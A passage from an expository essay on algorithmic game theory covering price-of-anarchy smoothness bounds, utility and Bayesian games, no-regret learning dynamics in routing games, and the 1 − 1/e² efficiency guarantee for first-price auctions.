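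This equilibrium is fragile, because A loses nothing by coming home, and once it has, B and C can each save two hours by doing the same. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that the worst-case equilibria behind tight bounds for congestion games are unstable in this way, so natural learning processes reach them from almost no starting point. They also prove that the bound disappears if b may be negative, even when all costs stay positive. Suppose each machine becomes 0.99 hours faster, so that x users need x − 0.99 hours. Each laboratory now needs 0.02 hours if all stay at home and 2.03 if all go elsewhere. Coming home alone would take 3.02 hours, so the bad equilibrium remains. It takes about 100 times as long as the optimum, although the loss per laboratory has fallen from 3 hours to about 2.

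### How the best parameters reveal the worst game

For c(x) = x, no permitted pair makes λ/(1 − μ) smaller than λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 do. Every choice of y and z puts a linear condition on λ and μ. Setting y = 1 and z = 1 gives λ + μ ≥ 2, and setting y = 1 and z = 2 gives λ + 4μ ≥ 3. Both conditions hold with equality at λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3.

The same two conditions describe the three laboratories. Each scanner has one user in the optimum and one in the bad equilibrium (y = 1, z = 1), while each server has one user in the optimum and two in the bad equilibrium (y = 1, z = 2). Roughgarden proved that, for any class of non-negative, non-decreasing cost functions, the conditions that determine the best smoothness bound can also be used to construct congestion games that attain or approach it. So no proof can give a better bound for these classes, even if it considers only equilibria in which no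 player randomises.

For polynomial costs of degree p, the worst ratio grows exponentially with p, but it grows only like p/ln p when each driver is a negligible share of the traffic. Neither worst ratio depends on the number of players or the size of the network.

### Competing for customers

For payoffs, the inequality points the other way. Write Πᵢ for player i's payoff and W for welfare. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if

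sum of Πᵢ(s∗ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·W(s∗) − μ·W(s),

and the same three lines give a welfare guarantee of λ/(1 + μ). The payoffs may add up to less than W, for instance because customers keep part of the value.

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, studied firms that compete by choosing where to open facilities. Let V(X) be the social value of a set X of open facilities. Vetta assumed that V is submodular, which means that a facility adds at most as much to a large set as to a smaller set contained in it:

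V(X ∪ {u}) − V(X) ≥ V(Y ∪ {u}) − V(Y) whenever X is contained in Y and u is not in Y.

The third café on a street, for example, reaches fewer new customers than the first. In a valid utility game, each player's payoff is also at least the amount by which welfare would fall if she closed all her facilities, and the payoffs add up to at most W.

If V also never falls when facilities are added, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimal welfare. If player i alone moves to her optimal sites, her payoff is at least the value those sites add to the other players' current ones. Now suppose instead that all current facilities stay open and the players add their optimal sites one player after another. Player i's sites then join a larger set, so by submodularity they add no more value than when she moved alone. Together, these additions raise the value from W(s) to at least W(s∗), because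 extra facilities never lower V. The payoffs from moving alone therefore sum to at least W(s∗) − W(s). This is smoothness with λ = μ = 1, which gives the guarantee of 1/2.

An example with two sellers shows that one half is tight. A café can open at the station, where customers are worth 100 a day, or in the park, where they are worth 99. A kiosk can open only at the station, and it gets no customers if the café is there too. The café chooses the station and earns 100, the kiosk earns nothing, and nobody serves the park. If the café opened in the park instead, the total would be 199.

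If the café's payoff were only what it adds to welfare, it would get 0 at the station and 99 in the park, and would choose the park. Vetta calls games with such payoffs basic utility games. The optimum of such a game is always an equilibrium, because a player's gain from any switch equals the change in welfare. Bad equilibria can still exist. Suppose two teams each have a district worth 100, and each team can serve either all of its own district or half of the other's. If both serve half of the other's district, each adds 50. A team that switched to its own district would also add only 50, because the other team already serves half of it. Both may stay where they are, with a total welfare of 100, when 200 is possible.

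The assumption that extra facilities do no harm can fail, for instance if V includes building costs. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016) restates Vetta's theorem, which in that case still gives one half, but with an additional term that depends on V.

### Where smoothness falls short

A smoothness bound covers players who randomise, so it cannot be lower than the worst ratio that randomising players produce in equilibrium. Suppose four players each choose one of six machines, and each machine's cost to each user equals its number of users. In an equilibrium without randomisation, each player has a machine to herself and a cost of 1. Another equilibrium has every player choosing a machine uniformly at random. Each player then meets each of the other three with probability 1/6, so her expected cost is 3/2. In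 games of this type (identical options for everyone, one resource per player, affine costs), the price of anarchy without randomisation is 4/3. No smoothness proof can establish that number, because the random equilibrium has a ratio of 3/2. The known proofs of 4/3 use further consequences of equilibrium.

The method fails for some models of network formation, in which players pay for links and want to be close to everyone else. Every player's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected. If one player switches to her links from the optimal network while the others keep their current ones, the network may become disconnected, so no finite λ and μ work. Researchers have still bounded the price of anarchy in such games by considering switches that depend on what the others do in the equilibrium.

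The objective also has to be the sum of the players' costs, or at most that sum. The framework therefore excludes the parallel links game of Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, where the objective is the heaviest load. When players can split their traffic over several routes, ordinary smoothness does not give the best possible bounds, but a local version that compares only outcomes close to each other does. These local bounds do not always extend to coarse correlated equilibria.

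### When players have private information

So far, all players have known each other's costs and payoffs. Suppose instead that each player has a type, such as the set of sites she can use, and that the others know only how likely each type is. Roughgarden (2014) proved in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* that if the types are independent, bounds from a suitable version of smoothness hold unchanged for Bayes–Nash equilibria. *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (2012) contains overlapping results, found independently. Such proofs usually assume that a player's payoff does not depend on the others' types, as in *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023).

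A player can't switch to her part in the optimum if that part depends on types she does not know. In the proofs, she therefore invents types for the others by drawing them at random from the known distribution, and plays her part in the optimum for her own type and the invented ones. If types are independent, her real type and the invented ones together look like a fresh draw of everybody's types, unrelated to what the others are actually doing, so the smoothness inequality applies on average. This step fails if types are correlated, because her own type then carries information about the others' behaviour.

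Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, worked out the consequences for valid utility games, using the first best as the benchmark. With independent types, every Bayes–Nash equilibrium still achieves at least half of the first-best welfare. A weaker guarantee of (1 − 1/e)/2, about 0.32, holds for a broad class of equilibria in which a mediator knows everyone's type and privately recommends actions.

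This number is the product of 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, and 1/2. The first factor accounts for what players may lose by acting on their own types alone, even if they cooperate fully. For example, suppose there are a thousand volunteers and a thousand tasks, and each volunteer can do only a small random selection of tasks, which nobody else knows. A planner who knew all the selections could almost certainly get every task done. If the volunteers instead follow rules agreed in advance, and each sees only her own selection, they leave about 1/e of the tasks undone even under the best rules. The factor 1/2 is the smoothness bound on how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best such rules.

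A mediator can push welfare below one half of the first best. Fujii's example amounts to 100 equally valuable sites, 50 kiosks that are each stuck at a random site, and 50 cafés that can go anywhere and take all the customers where they open. The mediator sends each café to the site of a different kiosk. A café expects equally many rival cafés at every site, so it has no reason to disobey. On average, only about 39 sites have a seller, while the optimum would cover about 89, a ratio of 0.44. The true guarantee for such mediators is between 0.32 and 0.44. It returns to one half if the mediator has to rely on the players' reports and the players must have a reason to report truthfully. The example doesn't meet this condition, because a kiosk could get rid of its café by lying about its site.

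With correlated types, the guarantee falls to the order of 1/√n for n players, and even the best Bayes–Nash equilibrium may do no better. Suppose 100 players each receive a card with ten columns, each containing a number from 1 to 100. All cards agree in nine columns, and in the remaining one, the odd column, every player has a different number. Each player picks one column on her card, and welfare is the number of different entries picked, where an entry is a column together with its number. Welfare would be 100 if everyone picked the odd column, but a player can't tell from her own card which column that is. On average only ten players pick it, and each of the other nine columns adds at most one entry, so expected welfare is at most 19. A mediator who knew all the cards could tell everyone the odd column and so reach 100. If each player's payoff is what she adds to welfare, nobody would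 gain by ignoring this advice.

Without a mediator, selfishness does not contribute to the loss, since the limit of 19 applies even to players who want only to maximise welfare. Fujii proves that every equilibrium in these games, with or without correlation, still achieves at least half the welfare of the best rules that let each player act only on her own type.

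## Does the guarantee hold when players learn instead of starting in equilibrium?

A bound proved by smoothness holds on average over time even if players never settle into an equilibrium, as long as each does about as well in the long run as her best fixed strategy would have done. Players who overreact to yesterday's delays don't meet this condition, and they can do far worse than the bound. But in some games, learners do much better than the bound because they almost never end up in the worst equilibrium.

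### The worst equilibrium and the best

When players split the cost of each link equally, the price of anarchy can be much higher than the price of stability, as in the earlier example of 100 players who all stay on the expensive link. With k players and two links that cost k and 1, the worst equilibrium costs k times as much as the optimum. No equilibrium of a cost-sharing game with k players can have a higher ratio, because each player could switch to her route in the optimal network, and even if she paid for that route alone, she would pay no more than the cost of the whole optimal network.

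*Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability* (2012) recounts a proof by Anshelevich and colleagues that, with k players, the best equilibrium costs at most H_k = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times the optimum. For 100 players, this is about 5.2 instead of 100. The proof uses a potential, a number that falls whenever a player makes a switch that saves her money. A link with price c and f users contributes c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/f) to the potential. A player who joins a link as its f-th user pays c/f and adds the same amount to the potential, and she removes that amount if she leaves. Every switch therefore changes the potential by the change in that player's payment.

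Now start at the optimum and let players switch one at a time whenever this saves them money. The potential falls with every switch and there are only finitely many outcomes, so the switching stops, and it can only stop at an equilibrium. Each link in use contributes at least c and at most c·H_k, which gives the chain that *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2008) also builds on:

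cost of this equilibrium ≤ its potential ≤ potential of the optimum ≤ H_k · cost of the optimum.

The earlier example in which players leave a shared route one by one shows that the ratio can nearly reach H_k, but the example needs one-way links, because with two-way links everyone could detour over the cheapest private link. Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani (2014), in *An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*, lowered the limit for two-way links to roughly H_{k/2} when k is large. The worst example known at the time had a ratio of only about 2.25.

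The price of stability applies when somebody can propose an outcome, such as a default route or a technical standard, and players keep to it if it suits them. For cost sharing, the proof also shows that if a designer starts the players at the optimum and then lets them switch to reduce their own costs, the total cost will be at most H_k times the optimum, whichever switches they make. The price of anarchy applies when nobody can propose an outcome, or when everyone is already on the expensive link.

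### From equilibrium to learning

People who play a game repeatedly may learn from experience without ever reaching an equilibrium. A player's regret after T rounds is her total cost minus the total cost she would have had by playing the best single strategy in every round, with everyone else's play unchanged. Learning is no-regret if the average regret per round falls to zero or below as T grows.

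A well-known method of this kind is multiplicative weights. The player keeps a weight for each option and picks options with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round she multiplies every weight by (1 − ε)^cost, where the cost is what that option had, or would have had, in that round. If the step size ε shrinks at a suitable rate, such as in proportion to 1/√t in round t, her average regret approaches zero whatever the other players do.

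The three-line smoothness proof uses equilibrium only to say that nobody gains by switching alone to her part in the optimum. Learners may well gain from such a switch in some rounds. Write sᵗ for the outcome in round t and δᵢ(t) for the amount player i would have saved in that round by playing s∗ᵢ. The proof then becomes

C(sᵗ) = sum of Cᵢ(s∗ᵢ, sᵗ₋ᵢ) + sum of δᵢ(t) ≤ λ·C(s∗) + μ·C(sᵗ) + sum of δᵢ(t).

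Averaging over T rounds and solving for the average cost gives

average cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s∗) + (sum of the players' average δᵢ)/(1 − μ).

Since s∗ᵢ is a single fixed strategy, the average of δᵢ is at most player i's average regret. If every player's regret vanishes, so does the last term, and the price-of-anarchy bound holds for the average cost. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the expected value of each δᵢ is at most zero by definition, so the bound holds without an error term. Roughgarden calls this the extension theorem. (Blum and colleagues had earlier proved bounds of this type for particular games and named them "the price of total anarchy".)

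In congestion games with affine costs, 1/(1 − μ) is 3/2, so if the players' average regrets add up to 2 per cent of the optimal total cost, the bound on the average cost rises from 2.5 to 2.53 times the optimum. This holds whatever learning methods the players use, even if they use none. A similar calculation covers players who ignore small savings. If every player's cost is at most 10 per cent above what she could get by switching, the bound rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

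The theorem does not imply that play settles down. In Roughgarden's game with four players and six machines, numbered 0 to 5, suppose the players use only even machines in some rounds and only odd ones in others. In every round, two players share a machine and the other two each have their own. If the players cycle through all such outcomes, each has an average cost of 3/2. Staying on any one machine would also have cost 3/2 on average, so nobody has regret, however long this goes on. A player who saw the pattern could switch to the next-numbered machine in every round, find it empty and have a cost of 1. This missed opportunity does not count as regret, because regret is measured only against fixed strategies.

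### Odd behaviour that no-regret play allows

Piliouras and colleagues argue that coarse correlated equilibria are too permissive to describe sensible players. In one of their examples, two players each choose one of two machines, and each player's cost is the number of players on their machine. Each can also pay a pointless fee of 0.2. Paying it is strictly dominated, meaning that a player does better without it whatever the other does. If the players use different machines, swap every day, and always pay the fee, each has a cost of 1.2 per day. A player who instead always used one machine without the fee would share it half the time, for an average cost of 1.5. Neither player therefore has regret, even though both play a strictly dominated strategy every day.

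This example stays well within the bound. The total cost is 2.4 and the optimum is 2, so the ratio is 1.2. It cannot exceed 1.5, because the players have no regret only if the fee is below 0.5. But the example shows that coarse correlated equilibrium poorly predicts what people will do. Whether real learners would behave like this depends on the learning method. Piliouras and colleagues construct no-regret algorithms that behave this way, but each follows a prearranged schedule and switches to ordinary learning only if the observed costs differ from those the schedule would produce. Players who use multiplicative weights from the start would soon stop paying the fee, because after every round the option with the fee loses weight relative to the same machine without it.

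A stricter test is whether a player would have done better by replacing one of her strategies with another wherever she used it. This test rules out dominated strategies altogether. Even players who pass it can keep moving chaotically, as Piliouras and colleagues show in a game with six players who have two strategies each. The chaos needs a perfectly symmetric start, though. In their simulations, tiny asymmetries eventually led the players into various regular cycles.

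Their objection about safety levels is that an outcome can count as nearly optimal under the bound and still leave every player far worse off than her safety level, the lowest expected cost she can guarantee herself. Suppose 100 players choose between two machines with the same costs as before. In the optimum, 50 use each machine and everyone has a cost of 50. If all 100 choose the same machine, everyone has a cost of 100, and the ratio of 2 is still within the bound of 5/2. Yet any player could toss a coin and expect a cost of 50.5 whatever the others did, since on average she would share a machine with half of the other 99.

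This is a good reason not to treat a ratio below 5/2 as evidence of reasonable play. But equilibrium and no-regret play rule out such crowding. A player without regret does at least as well as she would have with any fixed strategy, and so at least as well as with any random choice among them, including the one that guarantees her safety level. In the crowd, every player has high regret, because moving to the empty machine would cut her cost from 100 to 1.

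### Learners who overreact

This kind of crowding does arise when learners take large steps. Suppose two identical roads connect two towns, and each takes x^p hours when a share x of the drivers use it. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each road, which is also optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1. Now let all drivers use multiplicative weights with the same fixed step size. If 60 per cent took the first road yesterday, each driver becomes more likely to take the second road today. The split settles at one half if the steps are small, but if they are large, the drivers overshoot, and eventually nearly all of them take the first road one day and the second road the next.

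*The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) proved that for p = 1, the average travel time approaches twice the optimum as the steps grow. Piliouras and colleagues extended the result to higher degrees, where the ratio approaches 2^p. A trip takes an hour if everyone uses one road, but would take (1/2)^p hours if traffic split evenly.

The equilibrium becomes unstable if, after a day when everybody takes the same road, drivers cut their odds of taking it again by a factor of more than e^a, where a = 2^(p+1)/p and p is the degree of the delays. The table shows three values for each p: the factor e^a, the ratio that the cycle approaches for very large steps, and the price-of-anarchy bound for all networks with delays of degree p.

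| Degree p | Critical cut in the odds | Cycle's cost relative to the optimum, in the limit | Price-of-anarchy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 2 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 55-fold | 4 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 207-fold | 8 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 2,981-fold | 16 | 2.151 |

At degree 4, the loss is already close to its limit when the equilibrium becomes unstable. Just above the critical value, about 97 per cent of drivers crowd onto the same road each day, and the cost is about 14 times the optimum.

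These results don't contradict the extension theorem, because the drivers' regret doesn't shrink over time. In the extreme cycle, every trip takes about an hour. A driver who always took the first road would find it full one day and empty the next, and would need half an hour on average, so average regret stays at about half an hour per day. For p = 1, the extended bound is 4/3 of the optimum plus 4/3 of the regret. The optimum and the regret are both half an hour, so the bound is 80 minutes, and the actual trip takes 60.

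Chotibut and colleagues prove that when each road's delay is proportional to its traffic, the loss of efficiency is proportional to drivers' average regret. Let b be the first road's share of drivers in equilibrium, and let V be the average squared distance between its actual share and b. The ratio of average cost to the optimum is 1 + V/(b(1 − b)), and average regret is proportional to V. Drivers in these networks can therefore lose time in the long run only if they also have lasting regret.

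A 55-fold cut in the odds after a single day is less far-fetched if drivers react to minutes of delay and don't know how long the worst possible delay would be. With a fixed step size, doubling the total traffic multiplies a by 2^p. At degree 4, drivers who cut their odds of choosing a full road by a factor of 2.7 have a = 1. If traffic doubles, the same response gives a = 16, twice the critical value of 8. Piliouras and colleagues argue that one cannot expect drivers who learn independently to tune their step sizes to the total traffic and the shape of the delay functions.

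Shrinking the steps removes the problem in the long run. Average regret then vanishes, and Blum and colleagues proved in 2006 that traffic approaches an equilibrium in networks where each driver is negligible. But this can take very long. According to Piliouras and colleagues, the number of rounds needed with m roads and degree p grows at least in proportion to m^(2p), so at degree 4, going from two roads to ten multiplies it by about 390,000. Chotibut and colleagues add that if traffic keeps growing while the steps shrink, the instability can last forever.

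Averages over time can hide these swings. When the two roads differ, large steps make traffic chaotic instead of simply alternating. Even then, if delays are proportional to traffic, each road's average share converges exactly to its equilibrium share. Someone who saw only monthly averages would conclude that drivers were in equilibrium, even though many sat in a jam every day.

### Do learners reach the worst equilibria?

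Learners who adjust their choices in small steps often avoid the equilibria that make a bound tight, such as the one in which the three laboratories all go elsewhere and need 5 hours each instead of 2. Suppose B stays at home with probability q and C with probability r. A expects to need 5 + q hours elsewhere and 5 − q − 2r hours at home, so home is better unless both of the others are certain to go elsewhere. If B and C each stay at home with a probability of only 10 per cent, A expects to need 4.7 hours at home and 5.1 elsewhere, so learning leads away from the bad equilibrium.

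A small change makes the bad equilibrium stable, but it remains hard to reach. Suppose every laboratory that stays at home needs 0.1 hours of extra set-up time. A laboratory that came home alone would then be worse off, and the ratio is still 5/2.1, or about 2.4. But A prefers to go elsewhere only if q and r add up to less than 5 per cent, so learners reach the bad equilibrium only if they start out almost certain to go elsewhere. In the cost-sharing example, the equilibrium on the expensive link is similarly hard to reach. With 100 players and a cheap link that costs 1.01, a player expects to save by moving to the cheap link if each of the others has more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of moving too.

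Equilibria in which players randomise are usually unstable as well. If two players toss coins to choose between two machines and one starts to favour machine 1 slightly, the other does better on machine 2. Once the other shifts to machine 2, machine 1 becomes even more attractive to the first. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in games with a potential, which include all congestion games, every equilibrium with randomisation is unstable in this way, apart from degenerate cases. Learners can still spend a long time near a bad equilibrium. In simulations of a four-player game that also attains 5/2, learners that started near the bad equilibrium moved slowly towards it before turning towards the optimum.

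The bound of 5/2 is still a valid upper limit. Players who start exactly in the bad equilibrium and stay there have no regret, so a proof that relies only on the absence of regret cannot lower the bound. For learners who start almost anywhere else, though, it overstates the inefficiency.

Learning leads players to the worst cases behind two other tight bounds, 4/3 and one half. In Pigou's network, the narrow road is faster than the wide one until everybody uses it, so drivers who use multiplicative weights move towards the equilibrium with ratio 4/3 whatever their step size. In the example of the café and the kiosk, the café earns more at the station whatever the kiosk does, so it will learn to go there.

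An average over starting points can distinguish these situations. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points from which learning leads to it. The learning rule is replicator dynamics, the limit of multiplicative weights as the step size goes to zero. The resulting average price of anarchy lies between the price of stability and the price of anarchy. With m equal jobs on m identical machines, for instance, the price of anarchy for the heaviest load grows without limit as m increases, but learning leads to one job per machine from almost every starting point, so the average ratio is 1.

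In a game where two firms each choose a technical standard, the average ratio over starting points lies strictly between the best case and the worst. Each firm's cost is 1 if both choose the good standard, w if both choose the bad one, and w + 1 if they choose differently. The price of anarchy is w, but Panageas and Piliouras's argument shows that the average ratio is at most 2w/(w + 1), which is always below 2. For w = 2, Piliouras and colleagues calculate that about 74 per cent of starting points lead to the good standard, which gives an average of 1.26.

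These averages assume that all starting points are equally likely. If both firms already use the bad standard, they will stay with it, and their cost will be w times the optimum whatever the average is. Like the price of anarchy, the averages also change when a constant is added to all costs.

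## How efficient is a first-price auction?

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Payments cancel out, so welfare is the winner's value, and the optimum is the highest value among the bidders. If the bidders' values are independent, every Bayes–Nash equilibrium achieves at least 1 − 1/e² of the optimal welfare, about 86.5 per cent, and no higher guarantee is possible. A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, would reach the optimum, because bidders do best by bidding their true values. In a first-price auction, they have to guess how far below their values they can safely bid, and welfare is lost when the bidder with the highest value bids too low and loses.

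### When the lower value wins

A bidder who bids her full value gains nothing by winning, so everybody bids less. Auction theorists call this shading. If n bidders have values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each bids (n − 1)/n of her value in equilibrium. Two bidders each bid half their value, as in the earlier example, and ten bidders each bid 90 per cent. They all shade by the same rule, so the bidder with the highest value wins. This also holds for other distributions, as long as all bidders share the same one.

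In the uneven version of that example, a weak bidder's value lies between 0 and 1 and a strong bidder's between 0 and 2. Roughgarden and colleagues give the equilibrium bids for a value of v:

- weak bidder: 4/(3v) · (1 − √(1 − 3v²/4))
- strong bidder: 4/(3v) · (√(1 + 3v²/4) − 1)

The strong bidder faces less competition, so she bids further below her value. With a value of 1, she bids 0.43 and loses to a weak bidder with any value above 0.756. A weak bidder with a value of 0.8, for example, bids 0.465. These formulas imply that the bidder with the lower value wins one auction in twelve. The difference in values is usually small in these cases, and expected welfare is about 98 per cent of the optimum.

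Such formulas for the equilibrium are rare. William Vickrey, who founded auction theory, left the general case of two different uniform distributions open in 1961, and it took about fifty years to solve (Hoy, Taggart and Wang, 2018, *An Improved Welfare Guarantee for First Price Auctions*). Small changes to the values can also change the equilibrium completely. In an example from *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022), Bob's value lies between 0 and 1 and Alice's is always 2. Alice can then bid 1 every time and always win. If Alice's value is 1 instead, she has to randomise in every equilibrium, and none is fully efficient. In the simplest one, Bob wins 55 per cent of the time when his value is 3/4. A bound that requires no formula for the equilibrium is therefore useful.

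### A proof in two parts

Hartline, Hoy and Taggart (2023) prove such a bound in *Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria* by studying the auction's rules separately from the individual bidder's decision. Both parts of the proof use a bidder's critical bid, which is the lowest bid that would win given the others' bids. In a first-price auction, this is the highest of the others' bids. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 20 and 30, and each bids half her value. The bids are 5, 10 and 15, and the critical bids are 15, 15 and 10.

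Competitive efficiency, written μ (not the μ of the smoothness inequality), compares the auction's revenue with the competition that bidders face. With one item, this competition is the largest critical bid. With several items, it is the largest total of critical bids among bidders who could all win together. The auction has competitive efficiency μ if revenue is at least μ times this amount for all possible bids, whether or not they form an equilibrium. In the example, the revenue and the largest critical bid are both 15. Every critical bid is somebody else's bid, so it cannot exceed the highest bid, which is the revenue. A first-price auction of one item therefore has μ = 1. In auctions of several goods, μ can be much lower, because one bidder may keep many others from winning.

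Individual efficiency, written η, is about a single bidder. A bidding situation has individual efficiency η if

expected payoff + expected critical bid ≥ η · value.

A bidder's payoff can be low only if her rivals bid high, and high bids mean high revenue. If she knew her critical bid, she could bid just enough to win whenever winning was worthwhile. Her payoff and critical bid would then add up to at least her value, so η would be 1. For example, if the bidders with values 10, 20 and 30 know each other's bids, then bidding 10, 20 and 20 is an equilibrium when ties go to the bidder with value 30. Her payoff of 10 and critical bid of 20 add up to her value.

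Usually she has to choose one bid without knowing what the others will do, but η is still at least 1/2. Suppose she bids 15, half her value. If her critical bid is below 15, she wins and her payoff is 15. Otherwise, the critical bid is itself at least 15. Either way, her payoff and her critical bid add up to at least 15, so their averages do too. Her equilibrium payoff is at least as high as her payoff from bidding 15, so the inequality holds in equilibrium with η = 1/2.

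Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, obtained a better bound of 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, by considering a random bid. The bidder draws a number t between 0 and 1 − 1/e with density 1/(1 − t), the form used in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026), and bids t times her value. If she wins, she keeps a share 1 − t of her value, which cancels the density. So if her critical bid is a share c of her value, and c is below 1 − 1/e, her expected payoff is (1 − 1/e − c) times her value. Adding the critical bid gives (1 − 1/e) times her value. If c is larger, the critical bid alone is at least that much.

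No other way of bidding can improve this number. Suppose a bidder with value 30 faces rivals whose highest bid is at most d with probability (30/e)/(30 − d), for d between 0 and about 19. Bidding d then gives her an expected payoff of (30 − d) times this probability, which is 30/e, or about 11, for every d in that range. Her expected critical bid is about 8, so the two add up to about 19, or 63 per cent of her value.

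### Putting the parts together

For the bidder with the highest value in any single auction, the critical bid plus her payoff from the random bid is at least η times her value, and the critical bid is at most the revenue. The other bidders' random bids never exceed their values, so their payoffs from these bids are never negative. Therefore, the payoffs each bidder would get if she alone switched to her random bid, plus the revenue, add up to at least η times the highest value.

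This holds for every combination of values and bids, so it also holds on average. In equilibrium, nobody gains by switching, which gives

expected payoffs + expected revenue ≥ η · expected highest value.

The left side is welfare, so every Bayes–Nash equilibrium achieves at least 63 per cent of the optimal welfare. In auctions with μ below 1, the revenue must be divided by μ, which lowers the guarantee to μη.

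Like the smoothness bounds, this one extends to coarse correlated equilibria. According to Hartline and colleagues, if bidders make mistakes but each still gets at least 90 per cent of the payoff her best bid would bring, the guarantee falls only to 90 per cent of 63 per cent, or about 57 per cent. Changing the payment rule has a larger effect. If losers also have to pay their bids, η falls to 1/2.

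### From 63 to 86.5 per cent

For independent values, there was for many years a wide gap between this guarantee and the worst known example, in which the auction achieved 86.9 per cent of the optimum. The example came from *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue* (Hartline, Hoy and Taggart, 2014).

The proof of the 63 per cent bound undercounts welfare when the bidder with the highest value loses. It counts only what the winner pays, although the winner usually values the item at more than that. In the example with the two uniform distributions, a weak bidder with a value of 0.8 can beat a strong bidder with a value of 1 by bidding 0.465. Welfare is then 0.8, but the proof counts only 0.465.

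Hoy and colleagues raised the guarantee to 74.3 per cent by showing that such a winner cannot have too low a value. She could have bid as little as the bidder she beat, saving money and still winning some of the time. Bidding more is worth it only if her value is far enough above her bid. If values are independent, both bidders face the same third parties, whose bids cancel out when the two decisions are compared. In the example, this argument raises the amount counted from 0.465 to 0.495, which is still well below 0.8, but the improvement can be larger in other cases. Adding up these improvements numerically gives the figure of 74.3 per cent.

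Jin and Lu closed the gap with a different method. They looked directly for the worst equilibrium, and they described equilibria by the distributions of the bids instead of the values. Let x(b) be the probability that all of a bidder's rivals bid less than b. If she raises her bid slightly, she wins more often but pays more whenever she wins. At her best bid these effects balance, which reveals her value:

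v = b + x(b)/x′(b).

For example, if a single rival's bid is uniform between 0 and 1/2, then x(b) = 2b and v = 2b, so she bids half her value. We can use this formula to calculate values from bids, but there is no general formula for calculating equilibrium bids from values.

Starting from an arbitrary equilibrium, Jin and Lu change the bid distributions step by step so that the ratio never rises. They first cut up the curves that relate bids to values and reassemble them so that the same bidder has the highest value at every bid. They then flatten her curve until she has a single value. At each stage of the flattening there are two possible changes, and they prove that at least one does not raise the ratio. Finally, they replace her rivals with many identical bidders, each of whom has little effect alone. This leaves only her bid distribution to determine, and they find the worst one using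 the calculus of variations.

If the high bidder in this worst case values the item at 30, the highest values in the crowd reach about 21.9. But 54 per cent of the time nobody in the crowd makes a serious bid, so the high bidder has good reason to gamble on a low bid. She gets the same expected payoff, about 16.2, from every bid between 0 and 13.8, and she bids 0 a quarter of the time. She loses about a third of the auctions, to winners whose values average 17.6. Expected welfare is 25.9, or 86.5 per cent of 30.

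A crowd reduces efficiency more than a single rival with the same distribution of bids, because its members also compete with each other. They therefore shade their bids less, so a given bid comes from someone with a lower value. The 2014 example already had one high bidder and a crowd, and differed only in its bid distributions, which reduced efficiency slightly less. Gonczarowski and Segev see this series of results as an advantage of working with ratios, because researchers can publish gradually tighter bounds and build on each other's ideas.

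The example with the high bidder and the crowd also has fully efficient equilibria, but letting the seller recommend an equilibrium would not improve the worst-case guarantee. *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (Jin and Lu, 2022) modifies the example slightly so that only the inefficient equilibrium remains, while the ratio barely changes. The worst-case ratio is therefore 1 − 1/e² for the best equilibrium as well as the worst.

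### When values are correlated

The proof of the 63 per cent bound doesn't use independence, so the bound also holds for correlated values, for which it is tight. Vasilis Syrgkanis found an example with three bidders. The first always values the item at 30. The other two always have the same value, which is at most d with probability (30/e)/(30 − d), for d up to about 19. Each of these two knows the other's value, so they compete until both bid their full value. The first bidder therefore faces the distribution of rival bids that minimizes η. Every bid up to 19 gives her an expected payoff of 11, so she may as well bid 0. If ties go to her, she then wins only when the others' value is 0, which happens 37 per cent of the time. Expected welfare is 19, or 63 per cent of the optimum.

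With independent values, two rivals could not rely on having equal values, so they would bid less than the item was worth to them. A rival who beat the bidder with the highest value would then value the item at more than she bid, which is why the efficiency guarantee is higher than with correlated values.

Jin and Lu collect the tight guarantees for different assumptions about values and behaviour:

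| Bidders' values | Nash or Bayes–Nash equilibrium | Coarse correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Known to everybody | 100% | 63% |
| Private and independent | 86.5% | 63% |
| Private and correlated | 63% | 63% |

If nobody bids above her value, the 63 per cent in the first row rises to 81 per cent. For independent values, the tight number under this assumption is between 63 and 81 per cent. The guarantee of 86.5 per cent therefore does not hold for bidders who merely have no regret, because their bids may be correlated even if their values are not.

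### What the 86.5 per cent covers

The guarantee holds for any number of bidders and any independent distributions of values, and the seller does not need to know the distributions. With some tie-breaking rules, no exact equilibrium exists. For those cases, Jin and Lu prove that there is an approximate equilibrium that still achieves 1 − 1/e² of the optimum. In this equilibrium, no bidder can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by switching strategies.

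The theorem assumes that bidders are risk-neutral, caring only about their average payoff. This assumption matters a great deal in the example with correlated values, where the high-value bidder accepts a 37 per cent chance of gaining 30 although she could bid 19 and gain 11 for certain. A risk-averse bidder would take the certain gain, and the item would go to the bidder who values it most. But in other auctions risk aversion could cause new losses, for example if some bidders are more cautious than others and therefore shade their bids less.

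Each bidder must also know her own value, and it must not depend on what the others know. This is plausible for a painting that she wants to hang at home, but less so for drilling rights, where a rival's survey might change her estimate of how much oil there is. Bidders also need correct beliefs about the distributions of the others' values and about how those others bid. Someone who badly underestimates the competition may bid too low and lose more often than in any equilibrium. The bound for approximate best responses limits the loss of efficiency if such mistakes are small, and bidding data can help show whether they are.

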